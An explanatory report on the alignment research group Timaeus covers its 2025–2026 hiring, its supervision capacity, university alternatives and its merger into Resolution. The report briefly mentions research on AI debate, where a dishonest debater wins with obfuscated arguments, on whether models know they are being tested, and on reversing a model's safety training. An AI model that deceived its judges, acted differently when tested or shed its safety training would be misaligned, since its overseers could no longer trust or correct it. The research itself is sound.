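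In January 2025 Timaeus offered its first salaried research posts. The research lead needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a strong publication record and a history of leading technical projects. The two scientists needed at least a bachelor's degree, a strong mathematical background and research experience. They would mainly run experiments and write up the results, though senior scientists could lead their own projects. The engineer would build the research software and scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. Timaeus offered the engineering post again in August with nearly the same requirements.

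In January 2026 Timaeus set a higher standard for scientists than it had a year earlier. It required a graduate degree or equivalent and asked about publications as well as research experience. The job was less secure than in 2025 because each contract depended on a particular grant. Timaeus hoped to keep successful contractors but couldn't promise to until it had further funding. The contracts were shorter than most that universities offer postdoctoral mathematicians, but the pay was considerably better.

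Location could also affect an application. In 2025 Timaeus said it would strongly encourage staff to move to Berkeley or London, and that willingness to move might decide between two similar candidates. It also planned to sponsor visas. Timaeus had expected to have an office within six months, but that August it still expected to wait another six, and it also planned one in Melbourne. By April 2026 it had offices in all three cities and could sponsor visas for London, but only in some cases for Berkeley.

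### The three profiles of April 2026

In its last hiring round before the merger, Timaeus divided the scientist's job into three profiles. It expected that many of the best candidates wouldn't fit neatly into any one profile, and it didn't reserve a post for each, so the three new scientists could have included anywhere from zero to three theorists.

The **experimentalist** would apply susceptibilities to frontier models (the most capable AI systems) or study how models learn from examples in their input. The role required strong programming skills, including training models across many chips, and the ability to turn a research lead's general idea into a plan for experiments. The experimentalist needed enough theory to follow the direction of the research, but would contribute mainly by running and revising experiments quickly.

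The **theorist** would extend the mathematical foundations of SLT and its applications to alignment. Timaeus wanted someone with "mathematical maturity", comfort with proving theorems, and a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Programming experience was only a bonus, especially with Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and with tools that translate ordinary proofs into such languages. Theorists had to connect their results to experimentally testable predictions, so someone who wanted to prove theorems without regard to neural networks would have been a poor fit.

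The **computational statistician** would improve the sampling methods behind both spectroscopy and patterning. These are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, which explore a probability distribution through a long series of random steps. They include SGLD, the sampler used to estimate the LLC. The job required deep experience with such methods in high-dimensional problems and the ability to tell whether a sampler had converged. Judging convergence involves a lot of mathematics, as the uncertain LLC estimates for large models show, but Timaeus wanted someone who could also run the samplers on language models.

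All three profiles required a strong mathematical background, a good understanding of machine learning and an interest in alignment. None required detailed knowledge of SLT. Timaeus had not required it in any round since 2023, though from 2025 it asked for some familiarity with its research. This was sensible because few people had studied SLT, and it allowed mathematicians from other fields to learn the theory after being hired.

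Timaeus also gave preference to people who could supervise AI assistants well, a skill it compared to supervising graduate students. It reported that these assistants were already doing theoretical calculations, running experiments and writing code, and that the main difficulty was now checking their work. Candidates had to judge quickly whether work they hadn't done themselves was correct, and know which parts were most likely to contain mistakes.

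Mathematicians have an advantage here because they learn to find gaps in other people's proofs. The requirement was less favourable to new graduates, who have rarely supervised anyone, although demonstrated skill with AI assistants could make up for that. It also made the programming ability that Timaeus had looked for in 2023 less valuable. In July 2024, experience with language models had been only a plus.

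### How Timaeus selected people

The only published applicant numbers are from 2023, when 70 people applied and the team invited 10 to interviews. At least two of the 70, or one in 35, got jobs. The jobs in later rounds had much higher pay and stricter requirements, so these odds are a poor guide to an applicant's chances in 2026.

The team also posted advice for applicants after the 2023 deadline:

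- More than half could have improved their application by tidying their page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or by making a personal website. Reviewers had little time for each person and wanted to see at once which projects an applicant was proud of.
- Many applicants came from data science. The team advised them to complete a project in interpretability or a related area, because using machine learning is different from doing research on it.
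- Some applications failed on basics such as unanswered questions, poor punctuation or an overly casual tone.

The team turned down some decent candidates outright because they wanted part-time work, even though the call had encouraged talented part-timers to apply. It admitted that it had almost certainly made mistakes, since any such selection depends partly on chance.

The hiring process became longer as the posts became more senior. In July 2024 it was a half-hour conversation and a half-hour programming interview, in which Timaeus expected candidates to use language models. From January 2025 Timaeus added paid four-hour tests modelled on the actual work, followed by a call with Hoogland and van Wingerden, a technical interview and references. Timaeus announced the January 2026 posts only 17 days before the deadline, and the longest application window, for the engineer post in August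 2025, was under five weeks.

In April 2026 applicants had to describe a project that showed why they suited a particular role and profile. The next steps were a screening call, an optional programming assessment, a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. Timaeus encouraged people to take the programming assessment, but a theorist could in principle be hired without it. Strong candidates from earlier rounds, including people who had applied to work with Timaeus through MATS, could skip some steps. Timaeus aimed to make its first offers by late May for a start in June, the month it merged into the new organization.

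## Who could supervise new researchers

Timaeus could hire mathematicians who knew no SLT only if someone there had time to teach them. In its 2023 launch announcement, Timaeus wrote that a lack of "senior researchers and mentorship capacity" was what held AI safety back. It expected young people already in the field to grow into senior roles, but thought the problem too urgent to wait for them, so it planned to persuade established scientists to work on alignment.

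### What a supervisor needed to know

A supervisor at Timaeus had to know SLT, be able to run machine learning experiments and judge which alignment questions were worth the time. A project published three months after the merger shows why all three mattered. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove a bias from a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and they tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, whether or not these are correct.

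Wang and colleagues used patterning to reweight the training pairs for a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They tested the model on a benchmark with a hard section, in which the worse answer always has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on that section rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. But the model became much worse at judging answers to safety-related questions that a chatbot ought to answer. Wang and colleagues traced this largely to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with an ablation, an experiment that removes the suspected cause. When they then set separate targets for five subject areas, overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but the gain on the hard section was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points.

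The supervisor of a project like this needs to know SLT to judge when the patterning equation should hold, since it is exact only for very small changes in the data. Training the model from five random starting points and telling a real difference from noise takes experience with machine learning. Deciding that a bias towards long answers deserves the effort also takes some judgement about alignment. Wang and colleagues say it does because researchers who can't control even this bias have little basis for expecting to control anything more important. A supervisor who looked only at the overall score would have missed the collapse on safety questions.

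### The people in charge

In January 2026, Timaeus said that its engineers reported to Stan van Wingerden, the Director of Engineering, and its scientists to Daniel Murfet, the Director of Research, or to a project's research lead while working on that project. Timaeus didn't name the research leads in its job advertisements, so anyone counting them has to rely on papers and mentor lists. The MATS page for trainees who wanted to work with Timaeus lists only two mentors, Murfet and Jesse Hoogland.

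Murfet is the last author on most of the recent papers, and machine learning researchers usually put the senior author last. Hoogland led at least one project, a study of how the influence of one training example on another changes as a network passes through its stages of learning. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, credit Hoogland with conceiving the project, developing the theory and leading the research.

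Susan Wei, who had moved from the University of Melbourne to Monash University, was the last and corresponding author of another paper, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026). In it, Baker, Pathak and colleagues looked for prompts that make a transformer produce a chosen behaviour, such as one that safety testers want to find before release. They sampled from the transformer once, without a prompt, to estimate the prior it had learned, then reweighted those samples to work out which prompts would make the behaviour more likely. The method worked on small transformers trained on synthetic data, though it beat the standard method in only some of the tests. Most of this work is Bayesian statistics, so a statistician like Wei was a natural choice to lead it.

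Murfet also supervised purely theoretical work. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connected the learning coefficient to the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string of data a high probability if many short programs produce it. They built a program that generates data from a Bayesian model by choosing the model's weights more and more precisely as it runs. The error in the logarithm of the probability is at most 1/t² at step t and at most π²/6 in total, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's. The Solomonoff code length of the data is therefore at most the model's free energy plus a constant. The free energy's complexity term is λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of data points.

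| Work | Date | Senior researcher | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (Urdshals and colleagues) | October 2025 | Murfet | Statement of contributions |
| Influence of training data (Lee and colleagues) | October 2025 | Hoogland | Statement of contributions |
| Spectroscopy (Gordon and colleagues) | January 2026 | Murfet | Last author |
| Reinforcement learning (Elliott and colleagues) | January 2026 | Murfet | Last author |
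| Patterning (Wang and Murfet) | January 2026 | Murfet | Last of two authors |
| Elicitation (Baker and colleagues) | July 2026 | Wei | Last and corresponding author |
| Reward models (Wang and colleagues) | September 2026 | Murfet | Last author |
| Solomonoff distribution (Troiani and Murfet) | September 2026 | Murfet | Last of two authors |

I estimate from this evidence that Timaeus had between three and seven supervisors for a staff of about twenty in April 2026. The lower figure counts Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden, which leaves nearly six people for each. The higher figure adds four scientists who may have led projects without being last author. These are George Wang, first author of both patterning papers, and Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and David Quarel, who shared first authorship of the reinforcement learning paper.

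Six people each is not extreme, but the load was uneven because Murfet had the senior role in six of the eight papers and Hoogland also ran an organization.

Finding another supervisor with Murfet's range was probably harder than finding time for meetings. In September 2026 alone, he was last author of a paper with a proof about Turing machines and of another on an experiment with a large reward model. According to MATS, trainees met both mentors as a team every week and at least one of them individually every other week. At an hour each, individual meetings with six trainees would take three hours a week in total. Distance could also be a problem, because MATS lists both mentors in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 9 a.m. is usually 5 p.m. in London.

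### Attempts to find more supervisors

Timaeus's most direct attempt to find a supervisor was its search for a research lead in early 2025. It wanted one person to direct major projects, mentor its other researchers, work with outside groups and oversee papers. It doesn't seem to have announced an appointment. Murfet left the university at about the same time and became Timaeus's Director of Research. That job included many of the same duties, so his arrival may have made the search less urgent.

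Timaeus didn't advertise for a research lead in January 2026. In April, it said it would consider exceptional candidates but wasn't running a dedicated search. The 2025 advertisement didn't ask for supervisory experience, although mentoring was one of the duties. In 2026, Timaeus especially valued people who had supervised graduate students or managed a research team, and who had helped junior researchers become independent.

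Many people who fit that description have permanent university jobs. In the same post, Timaeus announced a Research Fellows Program that would let tenured faculty and other senior researchers contribute while keeping their jobs. Timaeus merged into the new organization about two months later, and it's unclear whether any fellows had started by then.

Wei's work with the group suggests that such an arrangement could succeed. Wei was one of the principal researchers in the 2023 call for assistants, and three years later was still leading work with Timaeus staff from a university post. But Wei already knew SLT, whereas a professor from another branch of mathematics would first need to learn it, and probably machine learning and alignment too. The program might therefore have taken up Murfet's time before it saved him any. Professors also have their own students and teaching.

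By mid-2024, Timaeus had also mentored newcomers through the outside programs MATS, Athena (for women entering alignment research) and ERA (a research fellowship based in Cambridge). At MATS, most trainees would join two to four other people in a team led by Murfet or Hoogland, who suggested several projects. One theoretical option was to prove that the samplers converge, which would help close one of the largest gaps in the work on the LLC. Applicants didn't need to know SLT, but MATS says the mentors looked by default for publications as evidence of research ability. The program therefore best suited people who had already learned to do research elsewhere.

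The clearest result of outside mentoring came through another program, Pivotal, which supported Jin Hwa Lee and Matthew Smith in the project on the influence of training data. Lee developed and ran the experiments on toy models, and Smith designed and ran those on language models. Hoogland supplied the idea and the theory, while van Wingerden helped with computing. Lee and colleagues also thank Pivotal's staff for guidance, and a co-working space in London for providing somewhere to work. An outside program can therefore provide much of the practical support, but this project still needed a senior person from Timaeus to direct it.

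Timaeus's advisers could help mainly with judgement about alignment. Evan Hubinger and David "davidad" Dalrymple were advisers at launch, and Adam Gleave later became an informal one. In comments on the Timaeus funding request, Gleave said he met team members about once a month, but had no board seat and no one reporting to him. He didn't know SLT well, so these meetings couldn't replace supervision of the mathematics.

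Events reached more people but gave each person less guidance. After the Berkeley summit, Timaeus organized or planned a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne, a conference in Oxford and online days for junior researchers to present their work, all before the end of 2023. It also collected project ideas for people who wanted to start on their own.

In August 2025 Timaeus ran ODYSSEY, a five-day conference in Berkeley on theoretical alignment, with the research groups PIBBSS and Simplex. The six-week program in Sydney that autumn was aimed partly at mathematicians who wanted to contribute but, as Timaeus put it, "lack a clear entry point". Researchers could also follow an online SLT seminar, where Hoogland presented the group's agenda in July 2025. Events like these can help a mathematician find a problem and someone to work with, but they don't provide a supervisor who would notice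 three months later that a sampler hasn't converged.

### Checking the work of AI assistants

In February 2025, Timaeus expected automation to start speeding up both its theory and its experiments that year. The jobs it advertised in January 2026 still did not require supervising AI systems. By April, the bottleneck had moved from carrying out research to checking it, so Timaeus began to favour candidates who had supervised graduate students. It also wanted people who could set tasks whose results could be checked. For example, a supervisor could have an assistant test a new sampler on deep linear networks, where the exact answers are known, before using it on a transformer.

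AI assistants could let a senior researcher direct more work, but they could also take away the tasks junior researchers used to learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 200 hours of calculations, programming and experiments, plus 10 hours of a senior researcher's attention. Five juniors working 40 hours a week can finish one project a week. If AI assistants cut the 200 hours to 20, the juniors could finish ten projects a week, but a senior researcher working 40 hours could check only four, which would need only two juniors.

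If the juniors can do half the checking, the senior researcher has time for eight projects. Each project then takes 25 hours of junior time, so all five juniors have work again. The number of juniors a group can use therefore depends heavily on whether they can also check work.

There are good reasons to expect the gain for senior researchers. In its launch post, Resolution compared the gain to the way some sciences put successful professors in charge of larger labs, so that their judgement guides more research. It also argued that combining theory with experiments gives people two ways to filter out false progress. But it warned that when work depends on research judgement, some mistakes by AI systems will be very hard to catch. The reward model's nearly unchanged overall score could mislead a hurried reviewer. Timaeus published no figures on how much time its assistants saved or how long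 checking took, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The loss for juniors is harder to measure because it would take years to appear. Wang started at Timaeus in 2023 as an assistant running experiments, and Lee and Smith learned the subject through similar work. By April 2026, AI assistants were doing this work too. A newcomer could still learn by checking the AI's output, especially with a mentor who explains what to look for. But Resolution wrote that people acquire research judgement through long experience and "intensive mentorship", which suggests that checking finished work may not be enough.

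The assistants probably increased how much Murfet and Hoogland could direct in 2026, but also increased the net time needed to train people who might later share their job. Juniors' experiments used to make up for some of the time supervisors spent on them, but they make up for less when an assistant can run the same experiments. When it launched, Resolution had no plans to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship, though Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, expects one of its teams to hire interns and junior researchers later.

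## Universities and other organizations that employ people for this research

Resolution did not plan to train newcomers, so a mathematician who still had to learn the subject in late 2026 would mostly have looked to universities. The university groups were small, often one established researcher with a student or a postdoc, and only some of them used SLT. A few nonprofits and public funders also paid for posts.

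### Melbourne and Monash

The University of Melbourne lost both of its senior SLT researchers: Susan Wei left in December 2024 and Daniel Murfet in early 2025. Neither is among the ten academic staff on the data science list on the university's *People* page. The list also omits Liam Hodgkinson, who gave a Melbourne affiliation on a September 2026 paper, so it doesn't reliably show who remains.

Hodgkinson's co-author Zach Furman moved from a research assistant's job at Timaeus to the University of Melbourne, the reverse of Murfet's move. Their paper acknowledges two Melbourne scholarships, so Furman is probably a doctoral student there. Their other two co-authors work at Iliad, an organization for mathematical research on alignment.

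Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied why gradient descent fails on some functions that a network can easily represent. The standard example is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the relevant input bits are 1. If the learner doesn't know which bits are relevant, the number of steps it needs grows faster than any power of the number of bits. A plausible cause is bad local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere.

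They tested this idea on tree tensor networks. Each node of the tree combines the vectors from its branches using a formula that is linear in each vector separately. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, a single node with eight weights can compute the parity of two bits. A tree of 99 such nodes can compute the parity of 100 bits with 792 weights.

Furman and colleagues proved that when the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum is a global one, provided its weights are the smallest that compute the same function. Difficulty can still come from saddle points, where the loss is level but falls in some direction. For the parity of n bits, they found a saddle where the loss falls no faster than the distance raised to the power n/2. With 100 bits, moving 0.1 away would lower the loss by only about 10⁻⁵⁰, up to a constant factor.

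The condition on the size of the weights is the Kempf–Ness condition from geometric invariant theory, a branch of algebraic geometry. Furman and colleagues also used Lean to check both main theorems by computer. This is an example of work on neural networks that needs a geometer and almost no computing power.

Wei is now an associate professor in the Department of Econometrics and Business Statistics at Monash University, also in Melbourne. Wei's CV from about the time of the move to Monash lists four doctoral students since 2019, including Edmund Lau, whom Wei supervised jointly with Murfet, and Kenyon Ng, who was then still working on a doctorate at the University of Melbourne.

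SLT remains one of Wei's stated interests, but Wei's talks from mid-2025 onwards, listed in *Recent & Upcoming Talks*, are about transformers as Bayesian predictors. One is about TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. Wei's July 2026 paper with Timaeus staff on eliciting behaviour is also mostly Bayesian statistics. Someone who wanted to study singularities would need to check whether Wei still has a suitable project.

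### Amsterdam and London

The University of Amsterdam has advertised an 18-month postdoctoral position in SLT for machine learning models. The researcher in charge, Patrick Forré, worked in arithmetic geometry before moving to machine learning. In 2025 the university's mathematics institute also advertised a *Postdoctoral Position on Mathematical Foundations for Explainable AI* in its stochastics group, which sought a statistician to develop new machine learning theory.

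Kamillo Ferry and Anthea Monod, of the mathematics department at Imperial College London, work on SLT directly. With Keisuke Yano of Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, they studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard way to adjust a large trained network with few computing resources. LoRA freezes a weight matrix with m rows and d columns and learns only a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If m and d are both 4,096 and r is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million. Many different pairs of B and A give the same correction, so the model is singular.

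*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives rules that make the simplest case easy to work out by hand. Suppose r = 1 and the best correction is zero. Then B is a column b, A is a row a, and the loss is proportional to |b|²|a|². The learning coefficient of |b|² is m/2, and that of |a|² is d/2. The product of two functions of separate variables has the smaller of their coefficients, so λ is half the smaller of m and d. A regular model with as many weights would have (m + d)/2, which is twice as large when the matrix is square.

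This calculation assumes that the data can reveal any change to the matrix. In a real network, the frozen layers may hide some changes. To find out when this matters, Ferry and colleagues took four steps:

1. They approximated the network's output as linear in small corrections.
2. They built a matrix from the signals that reach the layer and the sensitivity of the output to that layer.
3. They showed that if this matrix detects every relevant low-rank correction, λ follows a formula known since 2005.
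4. They analysed the remaining cases, in which extra corrections fit the data equally well and change the geometry.

In those remaining cases, the true correction may not determine λ, because another correction of a different rank can have a lower value. In their experiments on transformers and simpler networks, the matrix varied a great deal from layer to layer, so nobody can judge the complexity of a LoRA correction from the adjusted layer alone.

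Ferry and colleagues cite three other 2026 papers on the theory of λ, including one by Watanabe. Academic work on SLT therefore continues well beyond Timaeus's collaborators, although the researchers publishing it may not be hiring.

### Training dynamics without SLT

Many academics use other mathematics to study how neural networks learn. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) uses Stieltjes transforms, which encode how the eigenvalues of a large matrix are distributed. "Alignment" here refers to directions in the weight matrices, not to AI safety. French public AI research programmes funded the work, partly through a grant to two of the authors. One author used language models to review the proofs, find gaps and occasionally suggest simpler arguments, and all the authors checked the results. University mathematicians now need to be able to check AI-generated work, a skill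 Timaeus began to look for in April 2026.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on Energy Conserving Descent, a replacement for the usual training methods. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Singular learning theory relies on an unproven link between stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian learning, whereas Silverstein and Ganguli are changing the training method so that its statistics are known from the start. They still have to show that it works at a useful scale.

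The two communities are in contact. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) began at a retreat funded by the company Imbue, and it thanks Jesse Hoogland and dozens of university researchers for feedback.

### Nonprofits and public funders

Timaeus helped to fund Liam Carroll's post at the Gradient Institute. According to his staff profile, Carroll uses SLT to build tools for checking that AI systems are safe, and helps run courses. In 2024, Timaeus described a joint project with the institute to measure how easily someone could reverse the safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The profile predates any change the merger may have made to his funding, and it covers only one job, so it isn't evidence of a hiring programme.

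Adam Gleave said in 2024 that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open language models, had started doing research related to developmental interpretability. This suggests that the approach had spread, but not that EleutherAI had a job for a mathematician.

UK AISI reached far more people through grants than any of these groups could through jobs. It leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that received more than 800 applications for its first round, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The projects cover many fields, including mathematics and learning theory, and only some concern how networks develop during training. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one project on training, Benjamin Van Roy's mathematical model of how it can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

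According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. One of them pays for five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to work full-time for two years, though their topic is whether models know they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Each of the four Canadian projects gets $165,000 for one year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), which would pay for one or two people.

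The Alignment Project's payment terms suit universities better than small nonprofits. Both can apply, but according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI will pay monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones, and will consider an advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. A university can pay salaries while it waits, but an organization with a few weeks' reserves might not be able to. When UK AISI announced the grants, it said that applications would reopen in the summer, but according to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026. UK AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

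Elliott and colleagues extended SLT to reinforcement learning with funding from another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They also credit conversations with Marcus Hutter and Vanessa Kosoy during the mathematical AI safety programme in Sydney. So public money could support theorem-proving at a nonprofit as well as at a university.

| Organization | Kind of post | People or projects | Main mathematics | Recent example |
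|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne | Academic staff, scholarship | 2 people | Multilinear algebra, geometric invariant theory | Furman and colleagues |
| Monash University | Associate professor | 1 person, plus any students | Bayesian statistics | Paper on eliciting behaviour, July 2026 |
| University of Amsterdam | 18-month postdoc | 1 postdoc and a supervisor | SLT | Vacancy under Forré |
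| Imperial College London | Mathematics department | 2 people | Algebraic geometry | Ferry and colleagues |
| Gradient Institute | Staff researcher | 1 person | Applied SLT | Carroll's post |
| UK AISI | Research grants | 60 projects in all fields | Learning theory, among others | Stanford project on training methods |

### University and nonprofit posts compared

Nonprofits paid more than universities, except to beginners. The University of Amsterdam's *Postdoc Position on Embodied World Models*, a vacancy in another field, offers €3,546 to €5,538 a month, or about €49,500 to €77,300 a year with allowances of 16.3%. At $1.15 to the euro, that is $57,000 to $89,000, compared with the $80,000 to $160,000 that Timaeus offered in April 2026 before its location bonus. The difference is smaller at the bottom of the range. Doctoral posts in science at the University of Amsterdam now pay €3,204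 to €4,051 a month, or at least €38,000 a year, whereas Timaeus offered its first assistants $35,000.

Jobs at universities and at research organizations such as Timaeus are insecure for the first few years. Amsterdam's SLT position lasts 18 months, and Timaeus's January 2026 contracts depended on grants of six to 12 months. Universities offer better security only to the few people who get longer appointments. Wei was a lecturer at Melbourne for six and a half years, and for part of that time held a three-year research award from the Australian Research Council. Murfet left an established academic career to join Timaeus, which had about a year's funding.

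A university post also comes with students, and with duties that take time away from research. Wei's CV lists nine master's students at Melbourne in addition to the doctoral students, along with a 2024 probability course for 500 people and many committees. Timaeus staff didn't teach lecture courses, but a nonprofit can't award doctorates, so staff who wanted to supervise a doctoral student needed a university partner.

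Timaeus and universities differed less in freedom to publish than one might expect. In a reply to a reader of its launch post, Timaeus said its policy was not to publish by default, and that it would assess each project for whether the result might speed up AI capabilities. By mid-2024 it was aiming to publish in major conferences and journals by default, while still checking for that risk. Academics can normally publish without an employer making that judgement.

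University mathematicians have more choice of problem than those at Timaeus. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on AI safety from within their own fields and offers open problems that need no previous experience of the subject. One is to determine which of the many algorithms that fit the training data a network will learn. A professor with a secure post could start on this without changing jobs, whereas a theorist at Timaeus had to produce predictions that colleagues could test.

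Computing power matters mainly to people who run experiments. Timaeus had a budget for it and engineers who could run samplers on large models. UK AISI offers its grantees cloud computing that it describes as "beyond typical academic reach", which suggests that most university groups lack computing on that scale. Proving the theorems on tree tensor networks didn't require these resources, but testing them on a large language model would.

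People have moved between the two kinds of employer in both directions. Carroll went from a master's degree under Murfet to a grant from Lightspeed, and then to the Gradient Institute. Lau went from a doctorate at Melbourne to UK AISI. Furman went from being an assistant at Timaeus to a university place, apparently to work towards a recognized credential, which makes this move the most relevant to someone worried about leaving academia without one. None of these people has yet gone from a nonprofit to a professorship, so it's still unclear whether a few years at a nonprofit would help or hurt a candidate for a permanent academic post.

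## The merger into Resolution and what it offers mathematicians

Timaeus's leaders changed employers in June 2026. On 10 June, Jacob Pfau and six co-founders announced Sequent, a nonprofit that would pursue several theoretical approaches to alignment at once. Four of the founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus. Pfau came from UK AISI's Alignment Team, as did Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led strategy and operations for the £30 million Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, became chief scientist of Sequent.

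The founders then discovered that a friend had launched a formal verification company called Sequent about a month before them. Two weeks after the announcement, they renamed their nonprofit Resolution. The name refers both to resolution of singularities and to a rule for generating proofs in logic, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C".

At the launch, Resolution said more researchers from both teams would join but didn't name them, so it's unclear how many of Timaeus's roughly twenty staff moved. Timaeus's other co-founder, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, isn't among Resolution's founders, though he may have left before the merger.

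Neither organization seems to have announced what happened to the people who applied to Timaeus in April. Timaeus had planned to make its first offers by late May. Resolution later reported that its main grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and its profile on the job site Simplify dates the grant announcement to 9 July. So talks with the funder must have begun by 28 May, about when the first offers were due. Anyone who accepted an offer was joining an employer about to change its name, size and research programme. Resolution opened its own first hiring round in late June.

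### Why the two teams merged

The founders argued that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how companies build their most capable models. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive within a few years, and that small groups would struggle to have an effect in time. Automating research takes engineers and a lot of computing, and AI companies may share their newest models only with organizations that have strong security. A large organization can pay for engineers, computing and security once and use them in every project. It can also combine ideas that separate groups exchange too slowly. If superintelligence is three years away, two groups that share results every six months can do so only six times before it arrives.

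Their main example is the fit between SLT and scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help judge work that people can't judge unaided. In one method, debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that training rewards honesty. Resolution compares SLT to a set of knobs, in that SLT may show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

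Timaeus's patterning equation has this gap, because someone has to choose the target change in the network. Wang and Murfet could choose it in their bracket experiment because they knew which rule was correct. On a task that people can't judge, scalable oversight would have to supply the target.

Oversight theorists analyse debate as a game and look for equilibria, where neither side gains by changing strategy. But an equilibrium of honest debating helps only if training can reach it. The free energy formula implies that a learner may settle on a crude strategy with a low λ long before it has enough data to favour a more complex, honest one. Elliott and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning is a first step towards predicting when this happens, but it uses a gridworld, which is much simpler than a debate between two language models.

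In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Irving described another obstacle to debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the procedure but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument if neither debater could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the other would reply that a real flaw ought to be easy to point out. Irving said that this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, is easy to model mathematically but has no good solution.

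The founders also credited their experience of working together. UK AISI had funded the compression paper and was a partner in Timaeus's unpublished benchmark project, which Timaeus called singular psychometrics. Timaeus said the project lost some of its value when other researchers independently saw the importance of item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the theory's simplest form, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−θ)). Timaeus had hoped to detect differences in how models with the same θ reach their answers.

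The two projects are reasonable evidence that the teams could work together. But neither was about oversight, so they don't test the claim that SLT and oversight each provide what the other lacks, which was still a prediction when the teams merged.

### Arguments against a large theory organization

Small groups may have had little influence on AI companies because of their theories, not their size. Adam Gleave doubts that elegant approximations explain much about real networks, and that doubt would apply equally to a group of 80. Resolution's answer is to make several bets, any of which could fail. If it made five, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

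Resolution's bets aren't independent, though, because it relies on automation to speed up all of them. If none can succeed without automation, and automation has an even chance of working in time, the 41% falls to about 20%. These numbers are invented, but the founders aren't confident about automation. Less than four weeks before the launch, Pfau posted a paper called *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. The founders argue that this shared risk is another reason to work together, because when one team notices an obstacle to automation, the others can benefit from the solution.

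Gathering theorists in one organization could also make them think alike. Resolution criticizes AI companies for making too few kinds of bets on safety, and concedes that it will have to guard against the same tendency. It also admits that it will compete for experienced researchers who might otherwise have founded their own groups.

Resolution will depend on AI companies to use its results, however large it becomes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to show, by proof or small experiment, that one training algorithm fails at a known obstacle where another succeeds. The companies would then have to try the better algorithm on their own systems. The founders considered joining a company to get access to its models, but they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles. Counterexamples and impossibility proofs would therefore be as much a part of a mathematician's job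 at Resolution as positive results.

Early reactions were friendly. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 461*, wrote that Sequent improved the chances of having better alignment methods before AI systems start to build their successors, and valued its independence. His view carries some weight because he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose approach the founders think is insufficient. Under Resolution's launch post on LessWrong, one reader called the agenda "genuinely promising" and suggested that it also cover which goals to give a powerful AI. Another liked the prospect of a unified view of the alignment problem. Neither Clark nor these readers asked whether one large organization would achieve more than several small ones with the same money.

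### The grant and the research divisions

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says the $160 million for Resolution is its largest AI safety grant ever. It also lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, both established research groups. Resolution describes $108 million of its grant as a base. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

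The founders initially aimed to raise between $100 million and $150 million, so the base alone met their goal. It should last much longer than any funding Timaeus had. Paying sixty people $346,000 each, a mid-level salary at Resolution, would cost about $21 million a year. The base would cover five years of those salaries, but Resolution also plans to spend heavily on AI systems and computing. It is starting with only one funder, whereas Timaeus had two main ones, but it hopes to raise much larger sums from several sources once it has results to show.

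In June, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It may be growing faster. *Operations Staff*, a listing for a $198,000 post on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, describes an organization growing to more than 60 people in six months. The condition on the $52 million gives Resolution a financial reason to hire quickly, which could conflict with its wish to hire only people who need little guidance.

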